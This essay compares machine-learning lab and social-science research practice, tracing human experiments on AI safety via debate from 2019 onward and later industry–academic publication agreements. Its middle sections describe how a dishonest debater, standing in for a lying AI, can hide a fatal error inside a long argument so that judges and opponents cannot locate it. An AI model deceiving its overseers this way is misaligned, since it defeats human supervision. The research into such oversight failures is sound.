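# Machine-learning labs and social-science research practice: ethics review, preregistration, sample size and publication

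## How machine-learning labs and social scientists run their studies

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. In many alignment methods, developers learn what people want by asking them many questions, then train a model on the answers and use it to steer the AI system. These methods can fail because the training goes wrong or because people gave poor answers, which better training will not fix. Finding out how good the answers are requires a human-participant study, which collects data from people to learn something general about how people think or behave.

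Psychologists and other social scientists have a slow routine for such studies. Machine-learning labs are used to a faster one, which developed around experiments on software. When a lab and a group of social scientists plan a study together, they tend to run into trouble over ethics review, preregistration, sample size and publication.

### The 2019 proposal

In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI asked social scientists to join the work on alignment. Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), gave several reasons to doubt the answers people give to direct questions. People have biases, and they may lack the knowledge a question calls for, as when someone with no training in medicine or law has to say whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more reasoning than anyone can do alone. According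 to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be. A developer who trains on human answers therefore needs experiments to find out which ways of asking get good ones.

Irving and Askell worked out the argument for one method, debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed the year before. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers then train both systems to win. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one system says Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second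 replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports herself, only to follow the point once a system has made it. A false claim is risky because the opponent has an incentive to expose it.

In theory, debate greatly increases the range of problems a judge can settle. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time who decides alone can handle problems in the class NP, where the judge only has to check a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger. But the judge in this analogy is an algorithm, and so was the judge in their experiment. That judge, a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time without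 debate and 88.9% of the time when two agents competed to convince it.

That left the human judge untested. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help a biased judge reach better verdicts than she could alone, provided she was willing to adjust when someone pointed the bias out. They thought a judge who enjoyed hearing her bias confirmed would reward the debater who confirmed it, and training would then produce a system skilled at doing so. If they are right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. They offered the threshold only as an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on. Six years later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still called for experiments with people to settle the question.

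In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI debaters. With two human debaters and a human judge, the debate becomes a social-science experiment that needs no machine learning. They expected the findings about people to stay useful even if another method replaced debate. The experiment is hard to set up. Each question needs a true answer that the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, and a plausible false answer. The debaters must know more than the judge, but she still needs a few facts she can check. Nervousness or hesitation must not give the liar away, since an AI might show neither. The liar must also be good at lying, because if honest debaters win only against clumsy opponents, the result will not carry over to a system that has trained for millions of rounds. Researchers later ran debates between people,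 including those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with mixed results overall.

### What an informal trial can find

Before publishing, Irving and Askell tried a few debates among people at OpenAI. One was about whether two classes of computing problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. (P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly; BPP contains those it can solve quickly if it can make random choices and accept a small chance of error.) Both debaters were experts, and one was lying. Each could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question directly. The debaters wrote out nearly the whole exchange, with little input from the layperson in the room, so that the liar's manner wouldn't give the lie away. They then gave the transcript to several more lay judges.

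In Irving and Askell's first debate, the judge, a layperson, picked the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, which Irving and Askell describe as an easy but important mistake. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected it. In a second debate, on how fast a quantum computer can solve a standard logic problem, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. Several other people then read the transcript, as a check that the live judge had not relied on the debaters' faces. The live judge and all the readers identified the honest debater.

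This is a very good way to find faults. One session exposed a flaw in the design, and a second was enough to try a fix. But the two debates cannot show whether letting judges ask questions makes them more accurate, because the topic changed along with the procedure. The quantum question may just have been easier to judge, or its liar less skilled. The judges who agreed were all judging the same debate, so their agreement is weak evidence about the next one. If the second debate had also gone wrong, the researchers would naturally have changed something else and held a third. When researchers adjust a procedure until it succeeds, the last try will be a success whether or not the procedure is any good. Irving and Askell knew this and said that nobody should take the transcripts as real data.

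Social scientists call this kind of work exploratory because researchers are looking for a promising effect or design. The OpenAI debates, for example, led to the idea of a judge who asks questions. Confirmatory work tests such an idea on new data under a fixed plan. Here, researchers might randomly assign two hundred new judges to debates with or without questions, on many topics, and compare how often each group identifies the honest side.

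### The two routines side by side

In a machine-learning lab, a researcher tries a rough version of an idea, looks at the output, changes something and tries again, sometimes several times a day. Alignment researchers openly value working this way. Hughes and Perez share tools for increasing what they call experiment velocity in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, and Perez puts 70% of the weight on "getting ideas to work quickly" when describing what makes a strong collaborator. The habit makes sense when the subject is software, because a failed run wastes little and the researcher can repeat it from the same starting point.

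| Stage | Machine-learning lab | Human-participant study |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An idea and a rough first version | A design that settles the task, the measure and the comparison |
| Permission | Often just the team's own decision | Approval by an ethics committee |
| First trial | A run, which may already be the result | A pilot, which checks the materials |
| Commitment | The plan changes with each result | Preregistration |
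| Data | Model outputs, cheap to produce again | Recruited participants, in a number fixed beforehand |
| Analysis | Revise and rerun | The planned tests first, anything else under the label "exploratory" |
| Release | A preprint when the team is ready | Peer review, then publication |

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows why studies of people need more careful design than studies of models. In the study, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments after reading a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant judged only one debate, because people cannot forget one debate before judging the next, whereas a model judge starts fresh every time. Since a flawed first version uses up no participants, a lab studying models can skip the long design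 stage and learn within hours whether an idea is worth pursuing.

The next step is ethics review of research on people, done in the United States by an institutional review board (IRB) and elsewhere usually by a research ethics committee. *What Are IRBs?*, training material from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, explains that US rules require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. An IRB might ask a team studying debate how participants who have just read a persuasive falsehood about medicine will learn the truth afterwards. Review guards against researchers underrating a risk to participants because they want the study to happen, an error they are badly placed to see in themselves. Carro and colleagues had approval from the ethics committee of the University of Buenos Aires and informed consent from everyone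 who took part. A team that tests only software usually doesn't have to wait for such a committee and can change its design the same day it finds a fault.

A pilot is a small trial run before the main study, and is the step closest to what labs do every day. In *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues recommend pilots for checking whether participants understand the instructions and questions as the researchers meant them, which is what went wrong in the debate about P and BPP. They also warn against making undocumented changes during the pilot. A team that tries ten versions, keeps the one with the biggest effect and mentions only that one is still reporting selectively, but at an earlier stage. The US health institute NCCIH is stricter, and in *Pilot Studies* rules out using a pilot to test hypotheses. In a lab, the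 same run can serve as both trial and finding, which saves time but makes it hard for a reader to know how many other runs came before it.

Preregistration is a dated public or sealed record of a study's hypotheses, sample size and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. A team studying debate might register that it will recruit 200 judges, drop anyone who finishes in under two minutes, and compare the share of correct verdicts in two groups. *Preregistration*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychology experiments, gives the example of a study with five analysis decisions and five defensible options for each, which makes 3,125 possible analyses. A researcher who chooses among them after seeing the data can end up favoring a pleasing result without intending to deceive anyone. The same chapter describes a year-long trial of a mathematics app for children, whose published analysis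 showed larger gains among families who used the app often. A later analysis of the open data compared everyone who got the app with everyone who did not, and found no significant effect. Nobody can now tell whether the first team chose its analysis before or after seeing the data.

Medicine gives a rough idea of how much preregistration matters. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2016) reports that, among 55 cardiovascular studies, the share with a significant effect on the main outcome fell from 57% to 8% after the United States made preregistration compulsory for clinical trials. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in how people ran trials may explain part of the drop. Working without a fixed plan lets a lab pursue a surprising result as soon as it appears. Preregistration also allows this, provided the report says which results the team had planned to look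 for and which it found unexpectedly.

Researchers then decide how many people to recruit. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In the worked example in *Sampling*, another chapter of the same textbook, a study needs 64 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, half a standard deviation. A study with too few people can easily miss a real effect. Fixing the number in advance also guards against false positives, since a researcher who keeps adding participants until the result is significant has a good chance of reporting an effect that does not exist.

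Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect in the comparison they considered most demanding. They had 507, which was still too few for some finer questions. For example, judges who began with low confidence seemed to gain about four percentage points more from debate than confident judges did, but that difference could have been due to chance. The same paper analyses more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, which suggests how much more it costs to collect data from people.

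Recruiting people takes time, and a model may change or be withdrawn before the study ends. Researchers can use a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 on OpenAI's *GPT-5* page. This prevents an unannounced update from leaving early and late participants with different systems. Snapshots don't stay available for long, however. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists this one for shutdown on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

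In the slow routine, analysis consists mostly of taking care not to draw conclusions too early. Judges in the main debate condition of the Buenos Aires study went from 41.3% correct before reading the debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the gap of about nine points at the end is the more cautious estimate of what debate added. In another condition, where people read a debate and would later discuss it in a group, accuracy after the reading rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. This eleven-point gain was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the many tests it had run. The correction is necessary because roughly one test in twenty of a nonexistent effect will come out positive by chance. A lab working on software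 can often settle such a doubt by running the test again the same day.

Peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, should catch errors the team has missed. Machine-learning conferences use it too, but researchers commonly post a preprint, a version that has not yet been reviewed, so that others can use the result while the model is still current. When review comes after a study is finished, journals prefer striking findings, and studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished. Some journals now offer a Registered Report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the study begins and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. A lab that works by quick revision would not yet know, at that stage, whether it had anything it wanted to publish.

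## What happened to the collaborations proposed in 2019

OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* on February 19, 2019, and invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs. Several OpenAI researchers had also helped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati set up a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the group was still meeting regularly to discuss alignment.

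In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell wrote that aligning a highly capable system could take thousands or even tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates in millions of short sessions. Many social scientists would have to work out how to get good judgments from them.

One of Irving and Askell's prototypes shows why they wanted social scientists' help so early. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was in front of a judge who could not see it. One player was honest and the other lied. They could draw rectangles on the image, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But the judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, since people are slow to invent details and an AI might not be. Irving and Askell could not tell whether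 the honest player's success was real or came from flaws like this one. They were wary of running the game as a full experiment without drawing on social scientists' knowledge of experimental design.

### OpenAI's debates between people

OpenAI later ran debates between people. Irving said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), that he hired Beth Barnes to run them. Barnes had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. She, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving were the core of OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published in early 2020, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019.

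The team began with a plan that most experimental psychologists would recognize. Two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would act as judges, reading the transcripts and choosing an answer. The team would then compare their accuracy with how often judges were right before reading anything and, as a harder baseline, after reading a single explanation that might argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

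The workers tended to rush, and the team suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters, so it dropped this plan. It switched to capable, motivated judges who could ask questions and who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still went wrong too often. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or draw attention away from the weak part of an argument. Barnes and colleagues decided that they needed a procedure that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage. Their target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They chose this target partly because they could check it much faster than they could run a statistical comparison, and so could revise the rules more often.

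The shortcut was a sensible way to find failures. If a set of rules really gave 90% accuracy, five or more wrong verdicts in ten independent debates would happen less than 0.2% of the time, so one such result is enough to reject the rules. Small numbers are much worse at confirming success. Judges who were right only 75% of the time would still produce ten correct verdicts in a row about once in every eighteen attempts. Showing that debate raises accuracy from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 judgments in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

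From then on the team mostly tested its rules internally. It settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. When a debate failed, the team tried to state the problem precisely and write a rule to fix it. In one debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, the dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, though the water need not spill, but it does not increase if the term means the ice and the air together. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was attacked.

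The remedy was a form of cross-examination in which the honest debater could question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy would not know which meaning would be convenient later, so it would have to commit to one. This is easy with an AI system. People can't be copied, so for human debates Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two, in which a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the question.

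The team also had to solve problems that are routine in social science. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano report that workers recruited through another platform, Positly, judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive. The team wrote a short screening test and accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that judges could follow an argument but would probably not already know the answer. When debaters disagreed about what a puzzle meant, someone who had not seen the debate settled the wording.

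### The problem that changed the plan

*Debate update* also reported a failure that Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem and could not fix with another rule. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is, and an equally expert opponent cannot find it either.

A debater who has to defend a false answer can pick a related claim that has about an even chance of being true, then argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows if it is. One of these two steps must be false, but neither debater knows which. The debater can defend each step by splitting it in the same way, which hides the error among four steps. After ten rounds, the error is in one of 1,024 steps, and an opponent who challenges a step at random will almost certainly challenge a sound one. The opponent may be quite sure that the conclusion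 is wrong and still be unable to show the judge where the error is. Honest arguments can be just as long, so the judge cannot dismiss an argument for being complicated.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work only for arguments that are fairly small or that can survive a few errors. For other questions, developers would need a way to trust what a model has learned from its data. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory probably suited that work better than experiments with people. This is the most direct explanation on record for why OpenAI's debates between people ended. In April 2021, Barnes told Filan (2021) that she no longer worked on debate and that Christiano was starting a new research organization.

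The evidence for this change of direction was thin, as Barnes herself said. In the same interview she called "experiments" "a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing, and said that the team had not established the problem in a way that should necessarily convince other people. A reader of the December update asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes answered that it had not done so systematically and that she would be excited to see someone run such experiments. In 2025, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she thought it plausible that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the obstacle may have come partly from how people played the game, which a study with trained debaters could have helped to test.

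Ought, a nonprofit research organization, was meanwhile studying a related method called iterated amplification. A person or a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which others answer or split again. Developers then train a model to imitate the whole process. In Ought's Factored Cognition project, teams of people split the questions and combined the answers. To plan a vacation, for example, one person might look up flights, another the climate and a third the travel rules. Each participant should see only one piece of the problem, because that is all a model in the same position would see. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a tree of thirty questions therefore needs thirty people, whereas a debate needs two debaters and a judge. Ought later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models.

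### Irving at DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Irving was one of the main researchers on the 2019 debates. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were thanking him for comments on a draft. By July 2022, he led the scalable alignment team at DeepMind. While there, he told Filan that debate was still his agenda, but he was building up to it through language models. His team had used one model to find questions that made another misbehave, and had trained a model to support its answers with quotations. The second project was meant to give future debates more facts that a judge could check.

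After the move, Irving kept one lesson from the human debates, which was that judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think. He said this made the original design, in which a judge stays silent until the end, plainly wrong. But he had not yet built the full system, and he described the field as in its early days, with most of the major uncertainties unresolved.

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, originally named the AI Safety Institute. In the 2025 discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, he said the institute hoped to bring about more experiments with human participants. He invited researchers to collaborate and pointed academics and nonprofits to grants of up to £200,000. His profile page also lists a post on research areas in cognitive science for the Alignment Project, the institute's program for funding outside research.

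The paper by Brown-Cohen and Irving gives an idea of what a psychologist might be asked to study. It describes a form of debate meant to withstand obfuscated arguments. One AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second estimates how likely each one is to be true. The second system no longer has to find the hidden error, but its estimates must reflect its uncertainty about where the error might be. The method can reach a correct answer only if the argument still holds when one of those probabilities changes slightly. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They do not know how often real questions meet this condition, or whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Irving also worried about shared human biases, including people's eagerness to believe that a new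 safety method will work.

Irving and Barnes also discussed how to design the next experiments. Irving said that studies since the original debate paper had been underpowered in various ways, and so were unlikely to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes preferred experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and have to be right with very high reliability. She was less keen on testing whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because she thought this required so many participants that each session had to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that a high standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

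Barnes's argument is hard to dismiss as a lab's impatience, since a method that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% would be a poor way to supervise a powerful AI system, even if the statistical evidence for the improvement were convincing. A target of more than 90% reliability may lead researchers to choose fewer and better judges, but those judges may not resemble the people a company would eventually employ. Researchers still need a fair number of debates to know whether they have met the target.

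### Later studies with human judges

Other researchers ran formal studies of debate with human judges, mostly using reading comprehension. The judge answers a multiple-choice question about a long text without reading it, while the debaters know the text. This gives the experimenter a known answer and puts the judge at a real disadvantage.

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people familiar with a text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who read both arguments were no more accurate than judges who read neither, though selected excerpts from the text did help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a second study by the team that year, added a round of counterarguments,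 but accuracy still did not improve.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with practiced debaters and a fuller exchange. Julian Michael says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the team hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters could reveal verified quotations from the story, which gave the judge some facts to rely on. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, so better debaters could improve the result.

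Parrish and colleagues may have failed because their debates were too short or their debaters too inexperienced, but Michael and colleagues also changed the comparison in their later study. They tested whether two opposing experts were better than one unreliable expert, whereas Parrish and colleagues had tested whether arguments were better than no arguments.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates between language models, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Much of that gain could come from learning what the text said, so the comparison with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, is better evidence of the value of having an opponent. The 2026 study from Buenos Aires, which used claims about science and technology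 instead of stories, found that debate had a slightly smaller advantage over consultancy than Michael and colleagues had found.

These studies show that people can be useful judges of at least some debates. They are weaker evidence about the problem that stopped Barnes and Christiano. A question about a short story rarely needs an argument with hundreds of steps, and a verified quotation can often settle it, so a debater has little room to hide an error that the opponent cannot find.

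The work had also spread beyond the group that proposed it. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes research at Anthropic based on the original debate proposal and on a newer agenda developed there and at New York University. Its acknowledgments include Irving and Askell. The idea of testing debate on people therefore outlasted OpenAI's program, but the large hiring of social scientists that the 2019 paper seemed to promise did not happen.

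### Few jobs for social scientists

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, spent several years looking for ways for social scientists to reduce risks from AI. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, Gates estimates that the 2019 call led to perhaps zero to two suitable job openings a year. Readers had taken the call's title to mean that the field needed all kinds of social scientists. Gates thought the labs wanted a much narrower group, roughly the best quantitative cognitive scientists with PhDs, who run experiments on people, program regularly, understand machine learning and perhaps occasionally publish in computer science.

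OpenAI and Ought had been hiring around the time of the call. When Gates was writing, DeepMind had one position for someone to help with human experiments. An applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on human subjects. This is only one person's account, and the later interviews may have been different. An excellent experimental psychologist could fail such a process before anyone asked about experiments, although programming is a reasonable requirement for someone who will build experiments alongside engineers. In 2019, Irving and Askell had said that debates between people would need no background in machine learning, but that was harder to promise once models became part of the experiments.

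The work may also have appealed to fewer social scientists than its proposers expected. Gates had the right training, including an experiment with thousands of participants, but did not find the job attractive. Gates had gone into psychology to learn how people work, and making them imitate an AI procedure as closely as possible did not seem like a way to do that.

Some readers objected that Gates was describing the job market, not the need for research. One thought the field should eventually employ more than 5,000 social scientists. Gates accepted that the post was about jobs available at the time. The post's estimate therefore helps explain why so few social scientists joined the labs, but it does not show that the labs were right to want so few.

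### Weighing the causes

At OpenAI, the best-documented explanation is the change in research priorities. Barnes and Christiano found a problem they could not solve by changing the rules, and said that other kinds of research were more promising. Staff moves probably mattered too. The December 2020 update names only two main researchers, so the project could hardly continue once both had turned to other work. Irving had already left the core team by then, so Barnes and Christiano's finding cannot explain his departure.

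The lab's fast pace shaped the research, and the team gave up its statistical comparison partly because a simpler target allowed quicker revisions. In 2019 this probably did little harm, since a careful study would have measured a set of rules that the team already knew were faulty. By the end of 2020, however, Barnes and Christiano had a specific claim that someone could test on new people: that a skilled debater can hide a flaw which an equally skilled opponent cannot find. This was a good time for a confirmatory study, but the team moved on without running one.

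Progress in language models better explains what happened at DeepMind and Ought. Once models could debate, people no longer had to stand in for them. Irving and Askell expected research on people and models to merge as the models improved, so some of the decline in all-human experiments was part of their plan. But models that can debate replace only the human debaters, so how well people judge remains an open question unless researchers replace the judges with models too.

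None of these accounts gives ethics review, preregistration or limits on publication as a reason. There is some evidence that publication limits were not to blame, at least at OpenAI in these years, since Barnes and Christiano published their negative result in detail. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates the tightening of publication rules at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, after the debates had ended. Such restrictions could have discouraged later projects. The absence of complaints about ethics review and preregistration is harder to interpret, because a team that never reaches a formal study has less opportunity to complain about either.

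The CASBS meetings had even less visible effect. In their two write-ups, Barnes and her coauthors thank more than twenty people for ideas, comments or practical help, but none of the workshop's three organizers. The meetings probably had little influence on the debates OpenAI ran. There is no record of whether the two sides disagreed about method, lacked money or got busy with other things.

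## Agreeing on publication rights before the study begins

A study of how people judge AI systems often needs something only a company can supply, such as an unreleased model, internal data or money. In return, the company may set conditions, including limits on what the researchers can publish. The two sides should agree on these limits before collecting any data, when neither knows which findings the limits would affect. If a company first asks for a delay after learning that its model easily fools people, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting a secret or its reputation.

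Scientists worry most about a publication veto, a contractual power to stop researchers from publishing a result. Vetoes can mislead readers even when every published study is sound. Suppose an AI adviser has no effect on how accurately people answer questions, and many teams measure its effect, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of five percentage points. About half the teams will find a gain and half a loss. If the company allows only the gains to be published, the published studies will show an average improvement of about four percentage points, and a reader who checks each study will find no mistake.

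Companies' unpublished studies of people leave little trace, so it is hard to know how often companies hold them back. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about human uplift studies, experiments that measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. The interviews covered 16 studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the practitioners did not expect to publish the other three because of proprietary or security concerns. The true share of withheld studies may be higher, because only one of the people who agreed to talk worked at an AI company. But seven of the studies dealt with worst-case misuse by attackers, so researchers may have had their own reasons for keeping some results private.

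One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can secure publishing rights by contract. Whether a company agrees depends partly on the researchers' bargaining power, and a team that relies on one company for its model, funding and next project has little.

### The terms to settle

| Term | Why a company may want it | Why a scientist may object |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the data | Logs can reveal private conversations or how the model works | Outsiders cannot check an analysis if the company holds the only copy |
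| Access to drafts | Staff can catch errors and accidental leaks | Executives who learn of a bad result early can press for changes |
| Open-ended review | Lawyers and security staff need time | A review without a deadline can stop a paper for good |
| Right to comment | Staff know the system better than outsiders do | Authors who will need access again may treat comments as orders |
| Right to redact | Some details would help attackers or competitors | The company may cut the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion |
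| Right to delay | The company can fix a dangerous flaw before others learn of it | The findings may come out after the company has replaced the model |
| Veto | Some findings may be dangerous in any form | The published studies will look better than the full set |
| Control over unwelcome results | Rivals or journalists may exaggerate them | Readers will see only the results that suit the company |
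| Secrecy for participants | Participants may leak an unreleased product | Participants may feel unable to complain or report harm |

A company that can review a draft for as long as it likes can block the paper without a veto. Long reviews can also prevent replication. If a model snapshot lasts sixteen months, like the GPT-5 one, and a team spends ten of them designing a study, recruiting participants and analyzing their answers, a six-month review would use up the rest. Nobody could then repeat the study on the same model.

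Ownership matters most when researchers cannot get the data elsewhere. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out that in many other industries academics can often generate their own data, whereas social media companies have exclusive access to theirs. For a study of debate, any team can recruit judges and pay to use a public model, but a team studying an unreleased model depends on the company much as a social media researcher does. Whether or not the model is public, the researchers can ask to keep the judges' answers and a copy of every exchange the judges read, while the company keeps its internal logs and the model itself.

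Confidentiality rules for participants need separate treatment because participants have no part in the negotiations between the company and the researchers. The company may want people who try an unreleased model to keep quiet about it. Researchers may also want temporary secrecy, since judges who tell their friends the answers can spoil the experiment. A permanent ban on talking about the study is much harder to defend. Someone who found an exchange distressing must be able to tell a doctor, the ethics committee or a lawyer, and US research rules forbid consent forms that make people give up their legal rights. A reasonable agreement would limit the secrecy to named items, such as the model's identity and the test questions, and set an end date. People should learn of these terms before they agree to take part.

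### Social Science One

Social media researchers faced these problems before AI researchers did. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, listed four reasons why companies' data are often closed to scholars: consumer privacy, trade secrets, proprietary content and political sensitivity. They proposed separating the people who see a company's secrets from the people who publish.

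In this two-tier design, a commission of respected scholars gets access to all the relevant information and systems inside the company and uses what it learns to define research areas for other scholars, who do the research and publish it. According to *Gary King instrumental in developing new model for academic collaboration with industry*, an announcement from King's institute at Harvard (IQSS), the company has no right to review or approve their work before publication. The company can let the commission see sensitive material without having to trust every researcher who applies, and the researchers are free to report a result that is bad for the company.

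King and Persily first tried the design with Facebook in Social Science One, a project to study how social media affects elections. Seven nonprofit foundations paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council ran the peer review, as the project explained at its launch. Members of the commission signed confidentiality agreements at one of three levels, depending on what they needed to see.

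The arrangement dealt with the veto, but Facebook still had to deliver the data. King and Persily had expected this to take about two months, but by their account it took twenty. Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020, with random noise added to protect users' privacy. In September 2021, *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook had mistakenly left about half of its US users out of data it gave to researchers. Some academics had already analyzed the incomplete data. An agreement therefore needs a delivery date and a way for researchers to check the data, as well as a promise not to interfere with the paper.

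Margaret Levi, who helped organize the 2019 Stanford workshop on alignment, wrote with Rajala in *Alternatives to Social Science One* (2020) that the design was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but perhaps not for all types of data. Most debate studies would not need a commission, because the judges have consented to take part and the questions often come from public texts. An uplift study about biological weapons might need one, because even its test questions could be dangerous.

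### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, worked more closely with outside academics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose 15 other academics to work with Meta's own researchers on studies of the US presidential election, which allowed experiments that no outsider could run alone. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, they reduced what 23,377 consenting users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight preregistered measures of political attitudes.

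On paper, the academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence." *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Meta also said neither it nor its researchers had the authority to restrict the findings.

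Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours as an independent observer of the project. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission." In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he explained that Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. The academics could test changes such as showing posts in chronological order, but could not invent new features that might reduce polarization.

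The academics had also given up direct access to the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them this access, but those on this project declined to do so to protect their independence. They could read the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but could not work with individual users' data on their own computers.

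This left them dependent on what Meta's staff chose to mention. One team asked for data on who follows whom and did not get it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta's researchers answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more, as former employees had told him to expect.

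Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platform early, and they had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and many headlines took them as good news for Facebook. The order could have an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyze and leading journals like them. But according to Iyer, only six of the 17 planned papers had come out by May 2025, so the early ones had a long time to shape opinion. A company can mislead the public for years by getting its preferred results published first.

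The project strictly limited who could see results early. Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to learn of them until a few weeks before publication, and the academics agreed not to present them at conferences. This made it harder for executives to pressure the authors. But the company could not act on the findings while it waited, and the first papers came out two years later than planned. The team eventually relaxed these limits. A lead author could present unpublished results once Meta had checked the slides for privacy and legal problems, and Meta's researchers could then share the results inside the company.

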